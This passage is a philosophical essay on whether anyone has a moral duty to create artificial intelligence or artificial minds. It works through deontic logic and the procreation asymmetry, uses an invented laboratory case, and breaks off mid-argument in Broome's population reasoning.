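# Is There a Moral Duty to Create Artificial Intelligence?

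## What the question asks, and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do things people need intelligence to do, such as reason, plan, write and hold a conversation. Most of the moral debate about AI concerns how to build it safely and who should control it. A more basic question is whether anyone has a moral duty to create it. Philosophers were debating relevant questions before computers existed, including how much people must do to help strangers, whether the happiness of a possible child is a reason to have one, and what the living owe to the future.

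The question has become practical because companies are building ever more capable systems. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, describe "agents" built on large language models, which can reason across many fields and pursue long tasks with little human guidance. They also cite a Stanford index showing that corporate investment in AI worldwide doubled between 2024 and 2025, to $582 billion. Meanwhile, Senator Bernie Sanders has unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (AI that outdoes the best humans at every task) and to pause advanced development until guidelines are in place, according to the L.A. Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026). If there is a duty to create AI, such a law might forbid people to do what they ought to do.

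People disagree about whether such systems could themselves matter morally. According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, the main parties agree that the answer depends on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. The philosophers Jeff Sebo, Robert Long and Jonathan Birch argue for precaution, since AI systems may be sentient now or become so soon, and people could then make them suffer on an industrial scale. The neuroscientist Anil Seth replies that consciousness depends on the causal powers of biological mechanisms, so computation alone will not produce it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that this argument will ever end, and they propose a different test, taken from the political philosopher John Rawls. Under this test, a being is a person if it has a sense of justice and can form and pursue its own conception of a good life. They argue that an AI system could in principle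 meet this test without feeling anything. They do not think that any current system meets it, or that future ones will meet it by accident.

Nobody has settled the matter, but much of the argument about a duty to create is conditional, so it can go ahead anyway. We can suppose that a system would have a life that could go well or badly for it, and ask whether anyone would then have a duty to create it.

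### Two things that "creating AI" can mean

A great deal of confusion comes from using one phrase for two different projects. Tool AI is an AI system with no experiences or interests, valuable only for what it does for others. An artificial mind is an AI system that has experiences or interests of its own, so that its life can go well or badly for it. (The words "or interests" leave room for the view that something could have a stake in how things go without feeling anything.)

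A system's outward appearance is a poor guide to which of the two it is. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) discuss ELIZA, a 1960s chat program that imitated a psychotherapist using a small set of templates, and ASIMO, a walking robot from Honda. Some users talked to ELIZA for long periods under a strong illusion that it understood them. Schwitzgebel found ASIMO so cute that he thought he would be very reluctant to shoot it. Yet he and Garza assume that neither is any more conscious than a laptop. They contrast such machines with a possible AI that reasons like a human and has a human-like capacity for joy and suffering.

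A person can consistently want one of these things and oppose the other. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, does. His company is working toward superintelligence, but he has written that AI developers have "no right whatsoever" to create a new kind of conscious creature, the L.A. Times reports. He is sure that current systems are not conscious, and says that if consciousness started to emerge in training, he would call for everyone to stop until they could design it out. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, treats whether Claude is conscious as an open question. So the two companies differ partly over which of the two projects they might be engaged in.

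A duty to build useful AI is different from a duty to create AI that has a life of its own. If people must build AI because it would help to cure diseases, a laboratory that built an excellent drug-discovery tool would have done its duty in full, even if the tool had no inner life. But if people must create AI because happy lives are good and there should be more of them, even a million such tools would not help to fulfill the duty, because none of them would have a life.

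In practice the two projects may be harder to separate. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, warn that organisations training the largest models could inadvertently build conscious systems. A laboratory that sets out to make a tool may therefore run some risk of making a mind, and that risk counts against building the tool. However, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, includes the possibility that creating digital minds is not on the path to general-purpose AI. It also includes the possibility that people may decide against creating them for ethical reasons, to avoid taking on obligations to them.

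Those obligations could be heavy. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot with a fully human-like mind that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. Because the robot has a mind and expects to go on living, they compare switching it off to parents killing a child they no longer wish to support. They consider the decision to build it about as serious and irrevocable as the decision to have a child.

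### Duties, permissions and reasons

An act is a duty when not doing it would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), an entry on the logic of obligation and permission, gives the example of borrowing a friend's car and promising to return it by noon. Returning the car by then is a duty. Buying your friend dinner as well would be kind, but it is beyond the call of duty because it would not be wrong to skip it.

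An act is permissible when it is not wrong to do it. Buying the dinner is permissible, and so is returning the car, because any act that is a duty is also permissible. An act is optional when it is permissible either to do it or not to do it. Buying the dinner is optional, but returning the car is not. In everyday speech, people often use "may" for acts that are optional. A host who tells a guest "you may leave now" usually means that the guest may also stay, and "merely permissible" likewise means optional. But a doctor who may treat a man who has collapsed in the street may well have a duty to treat him. Calling the creation of AI permissible therefore leaves open whether it is optional or a duty.

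A pro tanto reason is a consideration that counts for or against an act and that other considerations can outweigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of smoking a cigarette. The pleasure of smoking it is a perfectly good reason to do so, though other reasons may still outweigh it.

The British philosopher W. D. Ross built a moral theory around considerations of this kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains, he recognised five basic duties: to keep promises, to make up for past wrongs, to return benefits, to do good, and not to harm. He called them "prima facie" duties, a phrase he admitted was unfortunate because they are not yet duties in the full sense, but considerations that a person has to weigh. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for lunch, and then finds a neighbour who urgently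 needs a lift to hospital. The promise still counts, and the friend can expect an explanation. But the duty all things considered, meaning the duty that remains after everything has been weighed, is to drive the neighbour to hospital.

Many arguments for building AI establish only a pro tanto reason. That AI might help to cure diseases is a reason to build it, but to show that there is a duty, one must also consider the resources it would take, the risks, and what else the same effort could achieve. Even if building AI is the best option, it may not be a duty. Buying your friend dinner would please them, and there may be little reason not to, but it isn't wrong to go home instead. If building AI would do the most good, a theory on which people must always do the most good implies a duty to build it, but common-sense morality does not by itself imply one.

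A duty also has to belong to someone. A town may have a duty to build a hospital for its sick even though no single resident has that duty. Similarly, humanity as a whole could have a duty to create AI even if no particular laboratory does.

The remaining term, "moral patient", refers to the beings to whom people owe something. A moral patient matters morally for its own sake. Butlin and Lappas contrast such beings with a wheelchair, which may matter a great deal, but only because its user depends on it. Slashing the wheelchair's tyres wrongs the user, whereas kicking a dog wrongs the dog, whoever owns it. An artificial mind would be a moral patient if its experiences or interests count for its own sake, as most people think a dog's do. Tool AI, like the wheelchair, would matter only because people depend on it.

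This is awkward to apply to creation. The dog exists, so one can point to it as the victim of the kick. But if a laboratory decides not to create an artificial mind, no mind has lost anything. Anyone who thinks the laboratory has still done wrong needs to explain what the wrong is, and the answer depends on where the supposed duty comes from.

### What a duty to create could rest on

One possible ground for such a duty is the good of the beings created. If an artificial mind would enjoy its life, that may be a reason to create it. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that it may be possible to make AIs that feel far more joy than a typical human, and that if morality simply required people to maximise happiness, they might have to create such AIs in great numbers, even if this meant substantial sacrifices. They add that most philosophers would reject so simple a theory. Many people also accept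 what philosophers call the procreation asymmetry, the view that a bad life is a strong reason not to create someone while a good life is little or no reason to create them.

Another possible ground for a duty is the continuation of intelligent life. Human beings may die out, and some people think it would be a great loss if nothing that thinks and values came after them. On this view, humanity might have a duty to leave a successor, meaning an artificial mind or a society of them that outlasts humanity or takes its place. Butlin and Lappas quote the AI pioneer Richard Sutton as saying that people should not fear "the inevitable succession from humans to AI". This is much weaker than saying that people must bring the succession about, and only the stronger claim would give anyone a duty.

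This ground is distinct from an appeal to the minds' own happiness, though the two are easily confused because both support creating artificial minds. If humanity were certain to flourish for as long as the universe allows, there would be little need for a successor, but the happiness of possible minds would matter as much as before. A small and not especially happy society of minds might be enough to keep intelligent life going, but it would do little to meet a demand for as much happiness as possible.

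The third ground is the good of people who will exist whether or not anyone builds AI. It is the most familiar of the three because it applies the ordinary duty to do good, which is on Ross's list. This duty requires whatever helps people most, which may be tool AI or may not be AI at all. If a new vaccine programme would save the same lives more cheaply, that would be a reason to choose the vaccines. Ross also thought the duty not to harm was weightier than the duty to do good, so on his view a technology that injures some people to benefit others is justified only if the benefits substantially exceed the harms.

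An argument for a duty to create AI can draw on more than one of these grounds, but each needs its own support. For example, evidence that AI would make people healthier does not support the claim that people must create minds for the minds' own sake.

### The laboratory case

An invented example lets us compare what different moral theories imply. A laboratory can do nothing, build a tool that raises existing people's total welfare by 2 million units, or create 1 million artificial minds, which lowers existing people's total welfare by 1 million units. It can choose only one of these options. Welfare means how well someone's life goes for them. Each artificial mind's lifetime welfare is +10 units if things go well and −50 if they go badly, and there is a 5% chance that they go badly for all the minds.

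| Option | Effect on existing people | Effect on the minds created |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | No minds exist |
| Build the tool | +2 million units | No minds exist |
| Create the minds | −1 million units | 1 million minds, each at +10 if things go well or −50 if they go badly; 5% chance that they go badly for all |

The numbers are invented. No one knows how to measure welfare this precisely, for humans or for machines, and no one has a well-founded estimate of how likely an artificial mind is to suffer. The 0 for doing nothing is a baseline for measuring the other two options, and does not mean that the lives of existing people are worth nothing. A life at −50 contains so much more bad than good that it is bad for the mind that lives it.

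The 5% risk "for all" is a 5% chance that every mind has a miserable life, and otherwise every mind does well. It does not mean that one mind in twenty is miserable while the rest are fine. This is a reasonable way to picture the danger if the minds are copies of a single design, because a flaw that made one of them suffer would be present in the others too.

The case also assumes that the laboratory knows the minds would be moral patients and the tool would not, which sets aside the dispute over sentience. The laboratory has made no promises about what it will build. The case includes no threat to humanity's survival, so anyone who wants to argue from the continuation of intelligent life has to add one.

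## Whether "no duty to build" means "permissible not to build"

If none of the arguments for building AI establishes a duty to build it, then not building it is permissible. But this doesn't show that builders may do as they like, because there would also be no duty to build AI if building it were wrong.

### Why the inference is valid

Deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, usually takes duty as basic and defines permission in terms of it. An act is permissible exactly when there is no duty to leave it undone. If O stands for "there is a duty to" and P for "it is permissible to", then for any act A:

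P(A) = not O(not A)

Philosophers call this relation duality. Possibility and necessity are related in the same way, since rain is possible exactly when dry weather is not necessary.

Let A be "not build". The definition gives P(not build) = not O(not not build). Not not building is building, so this becomes "not O(build)". (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this last step needs a further rule, which allows equivalent descriptions of an act to replace each other.) So "it is permissible not to build" and "there is no duty to build" mean the same thing, and inferring one from the other is valid but adds no information.

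"No duty to build" implies "permissible not to build" only if both claims are about the same agent. *Permissibility Is the Only Feasible Deontic Primitive* (Gustafsson 2020) describes a case in which Alice must do something and Bob must not do it. Not everyone must do it, but it is false that everyone may refrain, because Alice may not refrain. Similarly, "not every laboratory must build AI" does not imply that every laboratory may decline.

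Group duties, like the town's duty to build a hospital, raise a related problem. In *The Analysis of Norms*, Georg Henrik von Wright, a founder of modern deontic logic, imagines a captain who orders the passengers of an overloaded boat to make sure that one of them gets off. No particular passenger has to leave, but if they all stay, they will together have disobeyed. Similarly, even if no single laboratory has a duty to create AI, it could still be wrong for all of them to decline.

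There may also be several ways of not doing something. If the laboratory in our example has no duty to create the minds, then at least one of its other two options is permissible. But doing nothing might still be wrong if the laboratory has a duty to build the tool.

### What the inference leaves open

Whether there is a duty to build AI is a separate question from whether there is a duty not to build it. The answers can combine in four ways.

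| Duty to build? | Duty not to build? | Building is | Permissible not to build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Required | No |
| No | Yes | Forbidden | Yes, and it is a duty |
| No | No | Optional | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | A dilemma | No |

"No duty to build" is true if building is forbidden as well as if it is optional. Logicians call an act "omissible" if there is no duty to do it. Murder is omissible because nobody has a duty to commit it, and it is permissible not to, but it would be very odd to conclude that murder is optional.

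To show that building AI is merely permissible, one therefore also has to show that there is no duty not to build it. Refuting every argument for a duty to build does not show this, so one also has to answer the arguments against building, such as the argument that creating artificial minds would wrong them.

### Could building be both a duty and wrong?

In the dilemma row, a laboratory does wrong whether it builds or not. Standard deontic logic rules this out with the axiom that if there is a duty to do something, there is no duty to leave it undone. The familiar division of acts into required, optional and forbidden depends on this axiom, because without it an act could be both required and forbidden.

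The axiom also has a practical attraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* explains that a main purpose of a moral theory is to guide people, and that a theory that requires incompatible acts fails to do so. Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate theory would not allow such conflicts.

Some philosophers think these conflicts happen anyway. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which one of her two children will live. If she refuses, both will die. She seems to have a duty to save each child, and neither duty is stronger. These philosophers add that Sophie would rightly feel guilty whichever child she saved, and that guilt is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong.

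Their opponents reply that the feeling may be regret. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will deeply regret the pain, but she has done nothing wrong. On this view, Sophie has a single duty, to save one child or the other, and she fulfills it whichever she saves. I find this reply more convincing for two drowning strangers than for Sophie, but it shows that a terrible choice need not involve conflicting duties.

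A philosopher who believes in dilemmas can still keep the axiom. Sophie has a duty to save one child and a duty to save the other, but these alone don't give her a duty both to do and not to do the same thing. That contradiction requires another principle, that people who must do something must also do whatever it unavoidably brings about. Saving one child unavoidably means not saving the other, so under this principle Sophie must both save and not save each of them. Defenders of dilemmas who accept the principle have to give up the axiom, but many reject the principle and keep the axiom.

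A company could get into a similar position by promising patients that it will build a diagnostic system and promising its staff that it won't. Some philosophers who otherwise reject moral dilemmas accept that people can create them through their own wrongdoing. Others insist that there is still something the company ought to do now, whatever it did before.

The dispute does not affect the inference from "no duty to build", since there is a duty to build in the dilemma row. It matters more to someone who shows that creating artificial minds is wrong and concludes that there is no duty to create them, because that inference relies on the axiom.

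### "No duty" does not mean "no reason"

Even if building AI is optional, it may still matter a great deal whether anyone does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers have regularly mislabelled optional acts as matters of indifference. Most people think that giving a kidney to a stranger is optional, but whether to do it is not a matter of indifference in the way that choosing between a blue shirt and a green one usually is.

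Giving the kidney is an example of supererogation, which means doing good beyond what duty requires. A supererogatory act is morally better than something else the person could permissibly have done. The usual explanation for why it isn't a duty is that it would demand too much of the person. If "no duty" meant "no reason", there could be no supererogatory acts, because there would be nothing good about going beyond duty.

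People make this mistake when they stop discussing the benefits of AI once they have decided that nobody is obliged to provide them. A team of engineers who gave up years of income to build a cheap diagnostic tool might be doing something admirable that they had every right not to do. But building is admirable in this way only when the builders make the sacrifice themselves. In the laboratory case, creating the minds makes existing people worse off, and the laboratory cannot claim to be generous with other people's welfare.

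Not every theory allows for supererogation. If people must always do the most good they can, an act is optional only when it ties for best. On this theory, "no duty to build" nearly always means that building is wrong, because something else would do more good. In the laboratory case, someone who holds this theory and counts only the welfare of existing people would say that the laboratory must build the tool, and that creating the minds and doing nothing are both wrong.

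### "Not forbidden" does not mean "positively allowed"

Von Wright came to think he had made a serious error in treating permission as simply the absence of a prohibition. His reason was that new kinds of act keep appearing. Nobody could get drunk, he writes, before people discovered how to distil alcohol, so lawgivers had no reason to consider whether to permit it until then. He therefore distinguished weak from strong permission. An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it. It is strongly permitted if it also falls under the authority's rules, which roughly means that the authority has considered the act and decided to permit it.

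Strong permission comes in degrees. The authority may merely tolerate an act. It may also prohibit others from interfering, which gives the person what von Wright calls a right. Or it may order others to make the act possible, which gives the person a claim. His example is a constitution that grants every citizen a right to work. If no employer has a job for Mr X, nobody is stopping him from working, but his right is of no use to him unless someone has to give him one.

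A company that says "we are allowed to create artificial minds" could mean that no law mentions artificial minds, that the government has decided to tolerate their creation, that nobody may stop the company, or that the government must help it. A company confuses these meanings when it points out that no rule forbids what it is doing and then complains that a proposed ban would violate its rights. The absence of a rule gives it only a weak permission, which does not protect it against a new law.

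Gustafsson doubts von Wright's argument from new technology. He says that if legislators have not considered a new invention, people would normally regard using it as legal. He thinks a better example is a society with no legal system, where nothing is legally forbidden but nothing is legally permitted either.

He also points out that many moral theories do not involve an authority who gives permission. On these theories, an act is permissible because it conforms to a moral principle, which may cover acts that nobody has thought of yet. So morality may already cover artificial minds, even though the law has a gap because no one has ruled on them.

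### Duties that apply only to those who build

Someone may have no duty to do a thing, but a duty to do it well if they do it. McMahan (2018), in *The Ethics of Giving*, discusses a case from Derek Parfit. You can do nothing, or you can make a great sacrifice to save either a stranger's right arm or both of the stranger's arms. The sacrifice is the same whether you save one arm or both. It seems permissible to do nothing, but if you are going to make the sacrifice anyway, it seems wrong to save only one arm.

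The philosopher Joe Horton showed that such cases lead to a puzzle he called the all or nothing problem. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, sets it out with a case in which two children are in deadly danger and you can save one or both by sacrificing your arms. It is permissible to save neither, because the sacrifice is so great. But since saving both requires no greater sacrifice than saving one, it is wrong to save only one. If saving neither is permissible and saving only one is wrong, it seems that someone who isn't going to save both ought to save neither. That is hard to believe, since a child who could have lived would die.

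Horton's solution depends on what you are willing to do. If you are willing to give up your arms to save one child, losing them no longer excuses you from saving both, so you ought to save both. If you still refuse to save both, you ought to do the next best thing and save one.

Pummer raises two difficulties for Horton's view. Anyone who makes a sacrifice for others was willing to make it, so the view implies that no such sacrifice goes beyond duty. The view also seems to require less of selfish people. If two people both keep their arms, only the one who was willing to give them up has done wrong.

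Pummer instead rejects the assumption that if one act is permissible and another is wrong, a person choosing between them ought to do the permissible one. He imagines a button that saves a hundred children but drops you into a pit of red-hot coals, where you die in agony. A second button has the same effects and also saves another child's foot. Pressing neither is permissible, but pressing the first is wrong, because you could save the foot too without suffering any more. Yet it would be absurd to tell someone who will not press the second button that they must let a hundred children die. Pummer concludes that you have a conditional permission to do the next best thing if you are not going to do the best. I think this is the better solution, because it explains why saving one child is wrong without discouraging anyone from doing it.

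It does not follow that doing something badly is always better than not doing it. Pummer gives the example of a person who can say something nice, something nasty or nothing at all. If they aren't going to say something nice, they ought to say nothing.

AI could be like either case. Suppose building the tool would require such a great sacrifice from the laboratory's staff that they are permitted to do nothing. With the same sacrifice, they could build either the full version, which raises people's welfare by 2 million units, or a worse version, which raises it by only 1 million. Building the worse version for no reason would be wrong. But if the staff refuse to build the full version, people are still better off with the worse one than with none, as in the case of the two children.

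Now suppose the laboratory could create its artificial minds carelessly, for the same cost, with a 50% chance that they all have miserable lives. Each mind's expected welfare would be −20 units, the average of +10 and −50. Creating them carelessly is like making the nasty remark. Even if creating the minds carefully is permissible, a laboratory that won't take care ought not to create them.

A developer overlooks these duties when it says that it had no duty to build a system, so nobody can complain about how it built it.

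### A default is not a verdict

People sometimes call not building AI "the default". They may mean only that AI won't be built if nobody acts. That is a prediction, and it can be true whether or not doing nothing is wrong.

Others may have in mind the rule that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Von Wright discusses this rule as a way to close gaps in a legal system, and he notes that a system may or may not contain it. The opposite rule, that whatever is not permitted is forbidden, has a logical problem. If no law addresses an act, neither doing it nor refraining from it is permitted, so the rule would forbid both. A cautious government could avoid this by applying the rule only to doing things, not to refraining from them. It could then forbid building any new kind of AI system without its permission, and developers could comply by not building one.

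"Default" can also refer to the burden of proof. If those who claim that there is a duty to build have that burden, then others may proceed as if there is no duty until someone gives a good argument for one. This is reasonable in many debates, but it does not show that there is no duty, just as acquitting a defendant for lack of evidence does not show that the defendant is innocent.

The mistake is to infer "there is no duty to build" from "nobody has proved that there is a duty to build". Duality supports only the next step, from "there is no duty to build" to "not building is permissible".

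### If there are no duties at all

So far we have assumed that some moral claims are true. Moral error theory, which the philosopher J. L. Mackie defended, denies this. It holds that to call an act wrong is to say that it has a moral property, and that the claim is false because there are no such properties. If error theory is right, nobody has a duty to create AI, because nobody has a duty to do anything. It may then seem that everything is permissible.

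But "permissible" is a moral term too, and this leads to an objection, which Streumer and Wodak (2021), in *Why formal objections to the error theory fail*, present using the example of lying:

1. According to error theory, "lying is impermissible" is false.
2. Every claim is either true or not true, so lying is not impermissible.
3. Every act is either permissible or impermissible, so lying is permissible.
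4. According to error theory, "lying is permissible" is also false.

The third and fourth steps contradict each other, and some critics conclude that we should reject error theory.

One reply is that moral claims are neither true nor false. "The present king of France is bald" seems to be like this, because it presupposes a king who does not exist. Streumer and Wodak find the comparison unconvincing. They argue that a closer parallel is "Barack Obama has supernatural powers". Obama exists but has no such powers, and it seems natural to say that this sentence is simply false.

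The philosophers Charles Pigden, in *Nihilism, Nietzsche and the Doppelganger Problem*, and Jonas Olson reply by rejecting the third step, as Streumer does in earlier work. They argue that someone who says lying is not impermissible only denies that it has the property of being impermissible. It does not follow that lying has the different property of being permissible. People hear "it isn't wrong" as "it's permissible" because they normally assume that every act is one or the other. But a speaker can cancel this suggestion by adding that lying isn't permissible either.

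Streumer and Wodak support this reply with an analogy. Some communities used to classify objects as spiritually pure or impure. If a house is not spiritually impure, a believer will conclude that it is spiritually pure. Someone who thinks that nothing is spiritually pure or impure will deny both without contradiction. Similarly, a stone is not mortal, but that doesn't make it immortal. They conclude that "every act is either permissible or impermissible" is a substantive moral claim, even though it looks like a truth of logic.

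Gustafsson reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that an act can be permissible only if there is a moral law for it to conform to, so if there is no moral law, an act is neither forbidden nor permissible. He therefore proposes to define a duty as an act that is permissible to do and not permissible to omit. An error theorist can accept this definition without contradiction, although it rules out moral dilemmas.

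Tiefensee and Wheeler argue that error theorists must answer the logical objection directly. *On the Alleged Error of Formal Objections to Normative Error Theory* also defends the objection. In *Do formal objections to the error theory overgeneralize?*, Streumer and Wodak (2023) respond that duality is much more contentious than philosophers often assume.

I think the analogy with purity succeeds. If it does, the inference from "no duty to build" to "permissible not to build" is slightly less trivial than it looked, because it depends on there being moral truths. If error theory is correct, the premise is true and the conclusion is false. But this doesn't help anyone who wants to show that builders may do as they like. If duality holds, error theory contradicts itself, and if duality fails, the claim that building AI is permissible is no more true than the claim that it is wrong.

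## Whether there is a duty to create beings because their lives would be good

Philosophers have debated for decades whether we can have a duty to create a being because it would be happy. They have mostly had human children in mind, but most of their arguments do not depend on what the being is made of, so they apply to artificial minds too.

### The procreation asymmetry

Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive this year will have a genetic condition that makes its life short and full of pain. Most people think it would be wrong for them to conceive one. Suppose another couple know that their child would be happy, but decide not to have one, for no very important reason. Most people think they have done nothing wrong.

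Jan Narveson first discussed this pair of judgments in 1967, and Jeff McMahan named it "the Asymmetry" in 1981. Earl (2017), in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, states it as two claims, which we can call the misery claim and the happiness claim:

- Misery claim: if a person's life would not be worth living, that is a strong moral reason not to create them.
- Happiness claim: if a person's life would be worth living, that is no moral reason to create them.

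A life is worth living, in this sense, if what is good for the person in it outweighs what is bad for them. The happiness claim concerns only reasons that could ground a duty, so someone who accepts it can still think it admirable to have a happy child.

Economists seem to take the happiness claim for granted. Broome (1996) points out in *The Welfare Economics of Population* that when economists estimate the benefit of saving a young person's life, they count the person's extra years but almost never the lives of the children and grandchildren who will exist as a result.

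The two claims are hard to defend together. If a child's expected misery counts against having it, why doesn't its expected happiness count in favour? Neither the happy child nor the miserable one exists yet, so it isn't enough to reply that there is nobody whose happiness we need to consider. A defender of the asymmetry needs a principle that lets us ignore the happy child without letting us ignore the miserable one.

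### Nobody is wronged by not being created

Broome sets out two arguments that Narveson gave for the happiness claim. The first starts from the person-affecting view that an outcome can be better only by being better for someone. Existing with a happy life is not better for a person than never existing. If it were, never existing would be worse for her, but if she never exists, there is no one for it to be worse for. The second argument is that if the duty to promote people's welfare is owed to those people, a couple who have no child have not failed in it, because there is nobody they have failed.

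The argument about what is better for someone has a problem, because it also applies to miserable lives. If existing can't be better for a person than not existing, it can't be worse for her either, so creating a child who will live in agony makes nobody worse off.

McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, replies that a life of agony is bad for the child, even though it isn't worse for the child than never existing. This supports the misery claim but casts doubt on the happiness claim, since a happy life is good for the child in the same sense. Nebel, in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, instead tries to explain how a miserable life could be worse for someone than not existing without a happy life being better. His explanation starts from a similar asymmetry about early death and uses the idea of a conditional good.

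Narveson's argument about whom we owe duties to is stronger. If we create a miserable child, someone will have a complaint against us, but if we don't create a happy child, nobody can complain. One response is that a happy child would have something to be grateful for, and Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, notes the objection that the person-affecting view simply assumes an asymmetry between complaints and gratitude. But there is some reason to treat them differently. To wrong someone is to give them grounds for complaint, and I don't wrong a stranger by keeping my money just because they would be grateful for a present. So Narveson's argument shows that a couple who stay childless have not wronged their possible child, but it shows that they have done nothing wrong only if every wrong act wrongs someone in particular.

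The non-identity problem is a well-known reason to doubt that every wrong act makes someone worse off. Pummer imagines a carbon policy that would make each of the 8 billion people alive now slightly worse off, but would give the trillions of people who live two or more centuries from now much better lives. The policy would also change when people conceive their children, so those trillions would be different people from the ones who would have lived without it. If we reject the policy, we will not have made the people of the hotter future worse off, because they would not have existed if we had adopted it. A strict person-affecting view therefore implies that the policy is bad for 8 billion people and better for no one, which is very hard to believe.

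Some philosophers respond that we can wrong people without making them worse off. Plackovic (2022), in *Why (Even) an Anti-Natalist Should Accept a Duty to Procreate*, gives the example of a parent who has a child to use it for gruelling unpaid labour, but makes sure that its life is still worth living. The child seems to have a complaint, even though it would otherwise not have existed. On this view, wrong acts still have victims, but we can't identify them just by asking whether anyone would have been better off otherwise.

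### The view that only actual people matter

Another way to defend the happiness claim is moral actualism, the view that we have moral reasons to care only about actual people (those who have existed, do exist or will exist) and not about merely possible ones. If a couple decide not to have a child, that child is never actual, so on this view the happiness it would have had doesn't matter.

But actualism seems to undermine the misery claim. Earl presents the problem as a dilemma in which we must give up one of the two claims. If actualism is true, the misery of a person we have not yet created gives us no reason to avoid creating them. If actualism is false, possible people matter, and their happiness should give us a reason to create them.

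The philosopher David Heyd accepts actualism and gives up the misery claim. Christopher Belshaw thinks this is a mistake. According to McMahan, Belshaw argues that if a child's life would be so bad that we ought to end it as soon as it began, there must also be a reason not to begin it. McMahan adds that Heyd's view implies, as he and most people will find impossible to believe, that there would be no reason not to create someone who would spend decades in agony with no possibility of euthanasia or suicide.

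Belshaw then faces the reverse problem that if a reason to end a bad life implies a reason not to start it, a reason to save a good life should imply a reason to start it. He replies that death is bad only for someone who wants to go on living. Since a newborn can't want this, he concludes that there is no reason to save it for its own sake, and therefore no reason to create it.

Keeping the happiness claim in this way means accepting conclusions that are hard to believe. On Belshaw's view, future pleasures that a being doesn't yet desire can't make up for its suffering, however great they are. Since every baby will suffer to some extent, he concludes that, considering only the babies themselves, we should not start their lives and should end any that have started. McMahan objects that Belshaw gives no argument for treating suffering and pleasure so differently. He also describes a couple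 who could take six weeks to cure a condition that would leave any child they conceive with almost no sense of smell. If they wait, they will have a different child, who will enjoy food more. Most people think they should wait, but Belshaw's view implies that the extra enjoyment is no reason to wait.

In *Anti-Natalism and the Asymmetry* (2024), Belshaw calls the common view that starting good lives is permitted but not required "untenable". In *A Response to McMahan* (2024), he still denies that there is always some reason to start such lives.

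### Creation as a process

Earl tries to keep both claims by examining what "creating" someone means. He describes a woman, Anjali, whose doctor tells her that any child she conceives in the next six months would have a miserable life. She conceives anyway, because she wants to know what it is like to discover that she is pregnant, and ends the pregnancy in the first trimester, as she always intended. She may have done something wrong, but nobody has had a miserable life or been at serious risk of one, so the misery claim can't be about conception.

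Earl concludes that the two claims are about different stages of creating a person. A person's future misery is a strong reason not to finish creating them, and an actualist can accept this because by that stage there is already someone to protect. An actualist can also accept that a person's future happiness is no reason to begin creating them, since no one exists yet at that stage.

This is ingenious, but the objection Earl calls the Creation Machine is serious. A dying scientist can switch on a sealed machine that will combine a sperm and an egg and deliver a baby whose life will not be worth living. The baby does not yet exist when he presses the switch, and afterwards nobody can stop the process. Earl admits that his revised misery claim does not imply that the scientist should leave the machine off. He suggests that pressing the switch may be wrong for some other reason, such as adding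 unnecessary suffering to the universe, and says the case is very unrealistic.

Neither reply is satisfactory. If adding suffering to the universe is wrong even when there is no actual person to protect, we still have to explain why adding happiness isn't a reason to create someone. The machine is unrealistic for human beings, but a laboratory that starts a million finished copies of an artificial mind at once would be rather like the scientist.

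Earl also grants a consequence of his view that many people will dislike: if a person's future misery is a strong reason not to finish creating them, consistency favours a strong reason to finish creating someone who would be happy. He denies that this makes it a duty to continue a pregnancy, because other reasons may outweigh it and a woman's right to control her body may exempt her from it. But a laboratory that had partly created a mind that would be happy could not appeal to a right over its own body. Earl's defence of the happiness claim also works only if actualism is true, which he does not try to show.

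### Reasons that depend on someone existing

The most influential recent defence of the asymmetry compares having children to making promises. You have a reason to keep the promises you make, but no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. Nobody thinks that a person who has kept a thousand promises has for that reason done better than someone who made only ten and kept them all. But if you know that you won't be able to keep a promise, you have a reason not to make it.

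Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, argues that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on those people existing. Roughly, we have a reason to make sure that if someone exists, their life goes well. We can comply by creating someone and making sure that their life goes well, or by creating nobody. We fail to comply only if we create someone whose life goes badly. So we have a reason not to create someone who would be miserable, but no reason to create someone just because they would be happy.

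Frick's theory is better than simply asserting that misery and happiness count differently, because we already accept the same pattern for promises. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) criticise the theory in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* but consider it more plausible than earlier accounts. They describe it as a single principle about conditional reasons and two rules for drawing conclusions from it.

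The comparison can't show that happiness is like a kept promise. Frick thinks philosophers have gone wrong by treating well-being as something to "promote", as if people mattered because they are places to put happiness. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a reply to his paper, argues that he conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons to bring about valuable states with reasons that concern the individuals who have them. Frick's contrast does seem to leave out a possible position. A parent can love a child for the child's own sake and also think it good that the child came to exist. Almost nobody feels that way about a promise, because although they are glad they kept it, given that they had made it, it would usually have been just as good if the occasion for it had never come up.

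### Why adding a happy person can't simply be neutral

Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, quotes Narveson's summary of the common view: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome finds this view very attractive, but he thinks we have to give it up if it means that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse.

In the simplest version of his argument, a couple can have a child with a lifetime welfare of 2, have the same child with a lifetime welfare of 1, or have no child. Their choice affects nobody else.

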